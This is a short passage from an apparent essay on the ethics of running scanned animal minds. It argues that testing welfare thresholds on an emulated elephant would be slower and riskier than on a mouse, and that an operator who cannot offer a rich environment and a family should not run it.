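The search for thresholds would also be slower and riskier. An elephant might take months to show that its environment was inadequate, whereas a week is enough to learn something about a mouse's interest in toys. The operator would also have only one scanned elephant to learn from. An operator who couldn't provide a rich environment and a real family from the start would do better not to run the elephant.
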